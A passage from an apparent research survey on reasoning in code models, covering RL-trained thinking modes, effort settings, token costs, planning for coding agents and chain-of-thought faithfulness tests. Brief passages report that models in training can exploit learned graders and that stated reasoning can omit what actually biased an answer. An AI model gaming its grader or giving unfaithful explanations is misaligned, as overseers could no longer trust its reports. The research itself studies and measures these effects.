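The sum runs over all possible explanations z, and ∇ stands for the change in a quantity as the weights change. Reasoning before the code doesn't cancel this way, because different reasoning can lead to different programs and so to different rewards. The argument doesn't apply if the reward also grades the explanation, or if developers mix in ordinary fine-tuning.

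*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for reasoning models, and the separate role of each as an open question. Results from fine-tuning alone can be misleading. In Think Anywhere, the model averaged 61.0% at the start, 60.6% after fine-tuning and 70.3% after reinforcement learning, so stopping after fine-tuning would have led to the conclusion that pausing doesn't help.

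The advantage of pausing may also be smaller in models that reason at length. The reasoning-first model in these experiments wrote only about 300 to 440 tokens before its code. A longer trace can include a complete draft of the program, as Halim and colleagues saw in their traces, so the model can work through a difficult line before it starts the final version.

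## What do trained reasoning modes add on coding tasks, and at what cost?

On contest problems, switching on a trained thinking mode can raise pass@1 by 25 points or more, even in models that gain little from writing their own short plans. On easier tasks, it often adds only a few points or nothing, and the model still writes thousands of tokens before its code.

### Rewarding programs that pass

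Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how reinforcement learning produces such a mode. They started with a base model and a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer after it. For each training problem, the model writes 16 outputs. On a coding problem, each output has its own reasoning trace and its own program. Software runs each program on a set of tests and gives a reward if it passes, plus a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning in its marked place. It then compares each output's total reward r with the rest of the group:

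A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes an output more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose all 16 outputs follow the format, four of the programs pass, and a pass is worth 1. Then A is 1.73 for each passing output and −0.58 for each failing one. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, A is 0 for every output and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

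This procedure does not grade the reasoning itself. It applies the same value of A to the whole output, so training favours whatever text tended to come before passing programs. That text will often be sound reasoning, but a false remark in a successful trace also becomes more likely. Guo and colleagues avoided grading the reasoning with a neural network because a model in training can learn to exploit such a grader.

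Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million outputs in total, on mathematics, code and other subjects. The reasoning traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

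The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further training stages because the first model's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and the researchers trained the model on the results. They also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Guo and colleagues point out that the traces sound like a person thinking aloud partly because of this deliberate editing.

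The next stage of reinforcement learning raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 57.5% to 63.5% and its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 1534 to 1687. After all stages, the model scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench and had a Codeforces rating of 2029.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reported larger differences on Codeforces. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, was rated 808, higher than 11% of human competitors. The reasoning model o1 was rated 1673, higher than 89% of competitors, and an early version of its successor, o3, was rated 2724, higher than 99.8%.

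These differences don't show the effect of the reasoning text alone, because the models had different training and both o1 and o3 could run code while reasoning. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. A model that can only write text has to work through such examples in its text.

### Turning the effort up and down

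Many current models let the user choose how much the model reasons. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Qwen3 models enforce a limit by interrupting the reasoning, while Kimi K3's training penalises outputs that exceed a token budget for the problem.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the method in full. During reinforcement learning, the prompt includes an effort value b between 1 and 100, and each output loses some reward according to the length of its trace:

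penalty = min{C, k(b) × (reasoning tokens / reference length)}

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here C is the largest penalty, b_min is the lowest effort value used in training, and k₀ and τ are constants. Raising b by τ cuts the penalty per token to about 37% of its previous value. Training compares outputs only with others at the same effort value. When two programs both pass, the one with the shorter trace therefore scores much higher at low effort but barely higher at high effort. The public service offers three levels, at b = 50, 75 and 100.

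The earlier *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores with thinking off and at two levels of effort. These are pass@1 scores on version 6 of LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Thinking off | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.2% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |

Turning on thinking raised each model's score by about 33 points. Going from high to maximum effort added only 3 or 4 more, but at high effort the models already had few problems left to solve. On Codeforces problems, where they had more room to improve, the same increase in effort raised their ratings by 236 and 287 points.

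The limit on total text also rose, from about 8,000 tokens with thinking off to 128,000 at high effort and 384,000 at maximum. Most contest programs fit within 8,000 tokens, so the lower limit probably explains little of the 33-point difference.

More reasoning effort doesn't always improve results. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tested models on 312 tasks that involved editing a 3D program according to an instruction. Raising effort from medium to high increased one model's score from 64.7% to 70.8% and another's from 67.6% to 68.9%. A third model's score fell from 57.7% to 50.3%, while its average output grew from 29,600 to 45,800 tokens. The share of its programs that ran also fell, from 90% to 80%, so it may have run out of tokens on some tasks. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tested agents, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best below the maximum effort level.

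### Why a switch differs from a request for a plan

Turning on thinking mode raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's LiveCodeBench score by 33 points. In the experiments that paired planners with coders, its score fell by 3 points when it wrote its own short plans with thinking off. The two tests used different selections of problems, but that can't explain a gap this large.

A planning prompt asks for a kind of text that a researcher chose, and the model may have had little training in using it. In a thinking mode, the model writes the kind of text that reinforcement learning favoured because passing programs tended to follow it. The model can also check a draft without running it and discard it, which the planning prompt in those experiments didn't allow. Better results from a thinking mode therefore don't show that planning helps, since the gain could come from the extra length, the checking or the training.

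Turning reasoning on and off in one model gives a cleaner comparison than testing two models, because the weights stay the same. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) instead reports scores for separate thinking and ordinary versions. The 14-billion-parameter thinking version solved 66.3% of LiveCodeBench version 6, against 40.0% for the ordinary version. That gap includes the effects of any other differences in their training.

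But a model with thinking off has still had reasoning training, which may have changed its direct answers. Comparing its results with thinking on and off understates what the training added if those direct answers improved, and overstates it if they got worse.

Software typically turns off thinking in Qwen3 models by inserting an empty reasoning section, but the model can still reason in its visible answer, as the tests on mathematics questions showed. This can also happen with code. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) tested the small Qwen3.5-4B on 40 LiveCodeBench problems with thinking off. The model reasoned at length in ordinary prose before its code, and half of its answers hit a limit of 4,096 tokens. In such cases, comparing results with thinking on and off measures only what a separate reasoning trace adds to the reasoning already in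 the visible answer.

### Smaller gains outside contests

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, used the switch in Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, on 866 Python tasks. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro pair each original problem with a harder one, whose solution has to call the solution to the first. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects. The model saw the faulty code, often with the source of a failing test, and had to return a corrected function without running anything. These are averages over five runs:

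| Benchmark | Tasks | Thinking off | Thinking on | Median trace | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 tokens | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 tokens | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 tokens | 4 of 5 |

On HumanEval Pro, thinking raised the score in all five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.5 points for the average gain. The gain was statistically significant in only two of the runs, but with 164 problems per run, a gain of 5 points can easily fall short of significance. On MBPP Pro, the interval was −0.8 to 3.6 points, so there may be no gain. On BugsInPy, the score more than doubled, from about 11 bugs to about 26 out of 328, but that is still too few for practical use.

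The same model, Qwen3-32B, gains much more from thinking on contest problems. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found that thinking raised its score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests. Across the seven open models they tested, thinking gave no consistent benefit on expanded versions of HumanEval and MBPP or on BigCodeBench.

This fits the earlier argument about serial computation, because a contest problem often requires a long chain of deductions before the first useful line of code, while a BigCodeBench task depends more on knowing a library.

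Huang and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with three other reasoning models, and longer traces were not associated with higher scores. On HumanEval Pro, all four models scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although Qwen3-32B's median trace was about a third longer than the others'. On MBPP Pro, a 70-billion-parameter model generated a median of about 1,450 reasoning tokens and scored 65.7%, below Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The models differ in many ways besides trace length, so this doesn't show that any one of them would do as well with shorter traces.

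### What the tokens go towards

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the task was to return the two closest numbers in a list. Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning to produce a correct 12-line program of 103 tokens. It used 2,923 of those reasoning tokens to revise code, 1,541 to draft it, 1,496 to choose a method and 1,175 to understand the task. The finished function appeared in the reasoning, and the model then used another 211 tokens to check it.

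To see what is typical, the researchers split 104 traces from the four models into 3,943 short segments and labelled each by its main activity. Half of the traces came from code generation and half from bug fixing.

| Activity | Code generation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a strategy | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Checking a proposed answer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Making sense of the task | 17.1% | – |
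| Diagnosing the fault | 0% | 46.1% |

(The paper doesn't state the share of bug-fixing segments spent on making sense of the task.)

In code generation, the models tended to alternate between strategy and checking. After a stretch of checking, they turned to strategy 60% of the time. The low share of checking in bug fixing may help explain the poor scores on BugsInPy, although the models couldn't run the tests and so had less to check against.

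These are percentages of segments, not tokens, and the labels were often debatable, with the two main annotators agreeing on 68.6% of segments before discussing them. The sample also left out every trace longer than 3,000 tokens to save work. Since Qwen3-32B's median trace on HumanEval Pro was 3,318 tokens, this probably excluded more than half of its traces there, including those on the problems that were hardest for it.

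### Does a model need the whole trace?

For their truncation test, Huang and colleagues stored one full trace per task from each of the four reasoning models. They added the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each trace to the original task, and Qwen3-32B with thinking off then wrote a program three times per task. In the control condition, it received the full trace. This control is a better baseline than the original programs because writing a new program can change the result even when the trace is complete.

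None of the cuts caused a statistically significant loss, even when three quarters of the trace was gone. Averaging the reported scores over the four sources of traces gives these pass rates:

| Benchmark | No trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 68.3% |
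| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 7.3% |

The "no trace" column is Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off in the main experiment. On all three benchmarks, the score rises as the model receives more of the trace. On HumanEval Pro, half a trace gives about three quarters of the benefit of a full one. On MBPP Pro, the full trace adds almost nothing, so shortening it could barely lower the score.

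The significance test was also very unlikely to detect a loss. Because the researchers ran 180 tests, they applied a correction that requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/180, or about 0.00028. On HumanEval Pro, a cut could reach that threshold only if at least 13 problems went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way. That is a loss of 7.9 points, more than the 5.4 points that thinking had added to Qwen3-32B's score, so a cut could have removed the whole benefit without producing a significant result.

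Much of the later text in a reasoning trace checks and revises a draft, which can improve the outcome only when the draft is wrong. Cutting each code-generation trace shortly after its first complete function removed 31% to 46% of the trace on average. This lowered Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval Pro from 76.8% to 73.8% but raised QwQ-32B's score on MBPP Pro from 67.6% to 68.9%. Checking may rescue some programs and spoil others, so even a true average loss of zero would not show that the second half of a trace is useless.

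The model that wrote the programs may also have made up for some of what was missing, since it was capable enough to solve 71% of HumanEval Pro without any trace. The result doesn't translate directly into a rule for stopping early, because the halfway point of a trace can be found only once the trace is finished.

### When a cut-off trace does worse than none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Broken Chains*, which limited GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens each model normally used. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with a chain of thought and 53% when told to answer without any reasoning. At the 30% limit, it solved 7% and 47%. Grok 4.1 was the exception and still solved 83% with a chain of thought at the 10% limit.

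Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads models, but a simpler explanation is that the model may never have reached its answer. They cut off its output while it was still working, and they don't describe a separate step for getting an answer after the cutoff. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, a fresh call always had room to write a complete program.

Su and colleagues' cuts also removed a larger share of the reasoning on difficult problems, because they set one limit for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt type. At the 50% limit, a problem that needed twice the usual number of tokens would lose three quarters of its reasoning. Huang and colleagues kept a percentage of each trace, so a long trace stayed fairly long.

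*Broken Chains* used mathematical problems and lists coding among the areas it didn't test. A model can finish working out a solution as it writes a program, but it has less room to do so in a mathematics answer, which is usually one number.

The experiments by Twist and colleagues fall between these two designs and use coding tasks. They let a model reason up to a fixed number of tokens. If it was still reasoning at the limit, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the same model had to write its program with the remaining tokens. For most models, scores averaged over the six tests rose steeply with the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. Several models did better when forced to answer than when left alone, and one gained almost 20 points. Incomplete reasoning therefore doesn't generally mislead these models when they get the chance to answer. But on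 the contest problems, the two larger Qwen3 models often kept improving as the limit rose, so the later reasoning helped there.

### Paying for tokens that produce no program

Forcing an answer helped because some models otherwise often gave none. Twist and colleagues allowed 32,000 output tokens per task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs reached this limit while still reasoning and contained no program. In 94% of these cases, the model had got stuck repeating the same text.

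The test settings may explain part of this. The researchers always took the most probable token, which makes results repeatable but can make loops more likely. *Breaking the Space Barrier* reports that Qwen3.5-4B loops in thinking mode under this setting, and used some randomness to avoid it. The problem was also smaller in larger Qwen3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter model almost never ran out of tokens on the simpler benchmarks.

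Twist and colleagues divided all the tokens a model wrote by its number of correct answers. Qwen3-8B used about 32,000 tokens per correct answer with thinking on and 8,100 with it off. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs used about 300,000 with unlimited thinking and 61,000 with the best limit on reasoning. They chose that limit after seeing the results, so a user who had to guess it would probably save fewer tokens.

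This measure favours short answers to easy problems, since it counts problems the model could have solved without thinking. The cost of each additional solved problem is more relevant to someone deciding whether to switch thinking on. A rough estimate is the length of a typical trace divided by the gain in pass rate. With the medians from Huang and colleagues, this gives:

| Benchmark | Reasoning tokens per additional solved task |
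|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 3,318 / 0.054 ≈ 61,000 |
| BugsInPy | 3,469 / 0.044 ≈ 79,000 |
| MBPP Pro | 2,221 / 0.014 ≈ 159,000 |

The true figures are probably higher, because a few very long traces raise the average above the median. The true gain on MBPP Pro may be zero, in which case using more tokens would not produce any extra solutions. Using 61,000 tokens is worthwhile if a wrong function would take up an hour of a programmer's time, but wasteful if a test suite would catch the error and a second direct attempt would pass.

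Reasoning also takes time. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) compared models on simple and challenging data analysis tasks. The challenging tasks took about 496 more tokens and 15 more seconds than the simple ones with direct generation, and 644 more tokens and 33 more seconds with prompts that asked for explicit steps.

Asking a model to think less is an unreliable way to reduce token use. When Twist and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to keep its reasoning brief, or to consider only a few key aspects of the task, its average score fell by 17 to 19 points, although it had rarely run out of tokens without these instructions. Telling it to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens largely preserved its score, but most models given this instruction exceeded 8,000 tokens nearly as often as they did without it.

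## Does planning help agents that work on whole repositories?

A good plan can help a coding agent a lot. In two recent experiments, plans from a stronger model added about 15 percentage points to the share of real software issues that a smaller model fixed. Agents gained much less from their own plans, which they often didn't carry out.

### Planning with the repository at hand

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as opening a file, editing code or running a test. Software called a scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of turns.

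Unlike a model that plans from the task description alone, an agent can open the faulty file or watch a test fail, and change its plan if what it learns shows the plan is wrong. An agent therefore plans many times in one run, and telling it not to write a plan doesn't stop it from planning.

Most experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the repository, and must write a fix that passes tests the agent hasn't seen. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined one run per issue by the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. The model tried to edit the project's source code in 476 runs, and its first attempt came at a median of 60% of the way through the run's actions. Before that, it mostly ran commands and read files.

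Scaffolds handle planning differently. Claude Code and OpenCode have a plan-first mode, in which the agent explores the repository and writes a plan before it changes any code. SWE-agent instead puts a general workflow in the model's standing instructions: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it, and validate the patch. Models can also reason between actions, and OpenHands offers a "think" action for this. This reasoning accumulates over a long run, so *SWE-AGILE* (2026) has the model write a short digest of it at each step and carry that forward.

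### An agent's own plan and a stronger model's

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran the same Qwen3-Coder model inside Claude Code. A planner explored the repository and wrote a plan, and Qwen3-Coder then had 100 turns to fix the issue.

| Source of the plan | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
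| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

(Opus has two scores because the researchers tested it with and without letting Claude Code pass small jobs to other models.)

The model gained 5.4 points from its own plans, but it also had more turns. The planner could explore for up to 500 turns before the 100 turns of repair began, while the model without a plan had only the 100. Comparing the planners with one another is fairer because they all had the same turn limit, although a stronger model may also explore better. Qwen3-Coder's own plans added only 1.4 points (seven issues) in OpenCode and 1.8 points (nine issues) in the minimal scaffold mini-swe-agent, and these gains could be chance.

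Thangarajah and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder on the planning turns from 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7. The fine-tuned model resolved 53.8% of issues without writing a plan and 53.2% with one. Training on the planning turns therefore raised the share of issues resolved by 11 percentage points even when the model didn't write a plan, perhaps because those turns also taught it how to explore a repository in Claude Code.

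Patel and colleagues isolated the plan better. They took runs that had failed, rewound each one to shortly before the first source-code edit, and let the same model continue. The conversation, the files and the remaining turns were the same every time, and only an added message differed. These are the numbers of failed runs that then succeeded:

| Added message | Qwen3-Coder (223 runs) | Devstral-Small (174 runs) |
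|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14 |
| A request to reconsider | 13 | 17 |
| A plan from the same model | 12 | 20 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

Plans from Qwen3-Coder itself rescued only three more of its runs than no message did, while plans from GPT-5.6 Sol rescued 70 more. Self-contained problems showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol read only the transcript and couldn't open files, so it had no evidence about the repository that the agent lacked. It may have interpreted the transcript better, or it may have reproduced fixes from its training data, since the issues and their fixes are public.

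The agent's earlier exploration added little once it had the plan. A fresh agent that received the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans and started from the original repository solved 81 of the 223 tasks, though it needed twice as many model calls.

In live runs, each scaffold blocked Qwen3-Coder's first source-code edit and requested a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of issues resolved rose from 50.2% to 65.0% in SWE-agent, from 45.4% to 62.2% in OpenHands and from 37.0% to 43.0% in a third scaffold, Pi. These gains partly reflect the stronger model's knowledge, so they don't show that pausing to plan helps by itself.

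Agents can also follow a bad plan even though they can run tests. Patel and colleagues rewound 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when the agent continued without a plan, ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

The best time to give an agent a plan is less clear. On 161 failed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's plans rescued 27% when given after a fifth of the actions, 35% when given shortly before the first edit, and 31% when given after nine tenths of the actions. In paired tests, neither the 27% nor the 31% differed significantly from the 35%. The 31% rate is some evidence that a good plan can redirect an agent that has already started on the wrong fix.

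### Do agents carry out their plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then work through it in an ordinary agent loop. They counted a run as following the plan only if every step they could check appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 25% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and Gemma-4-26B in 12%. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share fell from 48% for the shortest plans to 4% for plans of more than ten steps.

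Some of that fall occurs because longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 80% would complete about half of its three-step plans and 11% of its ten-step plans. An agent can also be right to leave a plan after learning something new.

Oota and colleagues then built executors, programs that force the agent to keep to a chosen kind of plan, and success rose from 36% to 44%. The increase doesn't isolate the effect of following a plan, because one executor also revises the remaining steps after each result, another divides the work among several model calls, and a third carries out several plans and picks the best outcome. The agents also couldn't run tests, so they lacked one of the main ways to notice that a plan is wrong.

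Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, changed only the general workflow in SWE-agent's instructions. They collected 21,120 runs from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, mostly on SWE-bench Verified. Their compliance score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of the workflow's phases that the agent carries out, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity drops below 1 if the agent does work outside those phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits it, without reproducing the bug or validating the patch, gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of 0.63.

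All four models resolved fewer issues when the researchers removed the workflow. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small lost little, since they followed much of it without being told to, while the DeepSeek models lost more. But each model also solved 11 to 34 issues that it failed to solve with the workflow, and 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for chance differences between runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a wrong test, which misled it into repeatedly trying to make its patch pass that test.

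Agents given a workflow with a phase missing generally did worse than agents given no workflow. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the instructions left out validation, because it submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught. Some of the harm came from formatting errors rather than worse planning. When the instructions left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and many of those runs ended early.

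Repeating the full workflow every five steps raised the success of all four models. This is fairly clean evidence that the instruction matters, since the tools and the model stay the same. But the workflow is general advice that people wrote for any bug, so the result is weak evidence about plans that a model writes for a particular issue.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often in runs where they followed the workflow more closely, but this correlation is hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini followed the workflow more closely on hard issues and skipped phases on easy ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, more compliant than its successful ones.

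### Planning and code quality

Planning might matter more when an agent has to build on its own design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them, in 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of its earlier conversation.

The researchers compared a "just-solve" prompt, which only asks for a solution, with a "plan-first" prompt, which requires a written plan before the code. They measured code quality by verbosity and erosion, and lower is better for both. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. To calculate erosion, they weighted each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its length in lines, then took the share of the total weight in functions with more than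 ten paths.

Each cell gives the just-solve result, then the plan-first result:

| Measure | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages passing all tests, old and new | 11.2% → 8.2% | 10.7% → 9.7% | 14.8% → 8.2% |
| Stages passing all new tests | 26.0% → 21.4% | 23.5% → 25.0% | 28.1% → 24.0% |
| Stages passing the core tests | 60.7% → 62.2% | 62.8% → 63.3% | 66.8% → 67.3% |
| Erosion | 0.64 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.29 |
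| Verbosity | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.25 |
| Cost per stage | $0.66 → $0.68 | $0.72 → $0.83 | $1.51 → $1.61 |

With the plan-first prompt, the agents wrote cleaner code but completed fewer stages without any error. GPT-5.5 lost the most, 6.6 points, which is 13 stages. One early mistake can fail every later stage of a problem, so a few problems could account for that loss. The scores for the just-solve prompt also match the paper's main results, for which Orlanski and colleagues chose each model's best run with that prompt. If they had several runs to choose from, the comparison is biased towards just-solve.

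Planning may have contributed little to the cleaner code, because the plan-first prompt also includes instructions to refactor, document and write clean code. A third prompt, which lists bad coding habits to avoid, lowered erosion further on all three models, to 0.42, 0.28 and 0.21. Neither prompt did much to slow the decline in quality from one stage to the next.

### More effort instead of a written plan

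Users can also raise a model's reasoning effort without asking for a plan. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, collected 90 runs in which agents built the same web application, a shared board for team discussions. He scored each run on 14 criteria, giving 3 points if something worked on the first try, 2 if the model fixed it after a prompt describing the fault, and 1 if it never worked, for a maximum of 42.

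The main comparison of effort levels used Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 runs at "High" and 18 at the next level, "xHigh". The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8, because a repaired fault lowers the score by only one point. But the number of runs with no faults rose from 5 to 16, and corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The median cost rose by 9% to 29%, depending on the setup. Most of the faults that disappeared involved installing packages or building the container that the application runs in.

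The gain didn't always require longer output. In the basic setup, faultless runs rose from two of six at High to six of six at xHigh, while the median output was 46,000 tokens at High and 45,000 at xHigh. Higher effort didn't help when a short prompt asked for a polished visual design, where one run in six was faultless at either level. These results come from one application and one human grader, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work.

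Giving the agent a browser to test its work raised the median cost of the Opus 4.7 runs by 42% to 68% without making the application more reliable. Most faults on the first try were in installation and container builds, which a browser test can't detect.

Agents can also deliberate at length instead of testing. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 4,000 SWE-bench Verified runs by 19 models that are now old. Another model rated each run for signs that the agent relied on its own predictions rather than on feedback. Some agents planned at length without acting, some issued a series of dependent actions without waiting for results, and some stopped because they expected their fix to work. Models with higher ratings for this behavior resolved fewer issues.

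That correlation doesn't show that reasoning caused the failures, since a model that struggles with a task may both reason more and fail. OpenAI's o1 resolved 29.1% of issues at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort, and its overthinking rating was slightly lower at high effort. When o1 used its built-in tool-calling format, it resolved 47.7% and its overthinking rating fell by more than half. Some of the apparent overthinking may have been trouble using the tools.

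## How can one test whether stated steps shape the output?

Researchers can test whether a stated step shapes the output by changing that step while keeping the problem the same, but the result depends a good deal on how they make the change and which attempts they score.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which stated reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and correct if its statements are true and its steps follow.

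Suppose a model writes, "I'll use a dictionary because it needs only one pass through the list," and then writes a working program. The sentence is plausible and true, but it is faithful only if speed influenced the choice. If the model would have written the same program anyway because it is the most common one in the training data, the sentence justifies the program without explaining why the model wrote it. Reasoning can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a model misremembers a library function, states the mistake and then builds its program on it.

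Nobody can directly observe the "reasoning process" in this definition, so many papers test something narrower. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) call a trace faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps. Such causal influence is only part of faithfulness in the wider sense.

### The first tests

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed the prompt to include worked examples that favoured a particular answer, and let the model write its own reasoning. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answer followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples. This test can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not whether the explanation affected the answer.

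Lanham and colleagues altered the stated reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought per question.

| Test | What the researchers did | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer | An answer that was settled before the reasoning ended |
| Inserted mistake | Put an error in one sentence and let the model continue from there | An answer that ignores the reasoning |
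| Paraphrase | Reworded the start of the reasoning and let the model continue | Information hidden in the choice of words |
| Filler | Replaced the reasoning with rows of dots | A benefit from extra tokens alone |

The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy and filler didn't improve it, so neither a code hidden in its wording nor the extra tokens seemed to explain why reasoning helped this model.

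One of the inserted mistakes shows how a model can follow an error. In the question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

How much the reasoning influenced answers was largely unrelated to how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet answers were more sensitive to truncation and mistakes in the reasoning than on any other set except algebra. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, perhaps because the larger model could often answer without reasoning.

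*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ways of prompting by truncating and corrupting the models' stated reasoning. Corrupting a step changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into subquestions than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

### Putting the test into a formula

A yes-or-no test misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. Let q be the question, r the original reasoning, a the answer the model gave, and r′ the reasoning after an edit. Swaroop and colleagues measure

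log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′).

If the edit lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the edit did not change that probability.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) writes the edit as do(s_k = s′_k), where s_k is the k-th step. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the experimenter sets the step instead of waiting for the model to write s′_k itself. This keeps the experimenter from mistaking correlation for influence. Khanzadeh keeps the steps before k and has the model generate all the later ones again.

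Swaroop and colleagues also tried freezing the later steps, so that only the edited step differs, and removing a step and everything after it. The scores are averages for two models that they had fine-tuned only for accuracy. SVAMP has arithmetic word problems, like GSM8K, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine several facts.

| Model and questions | Later steps regenerated | Later steps frozen | Step and all later ones removed |
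|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |

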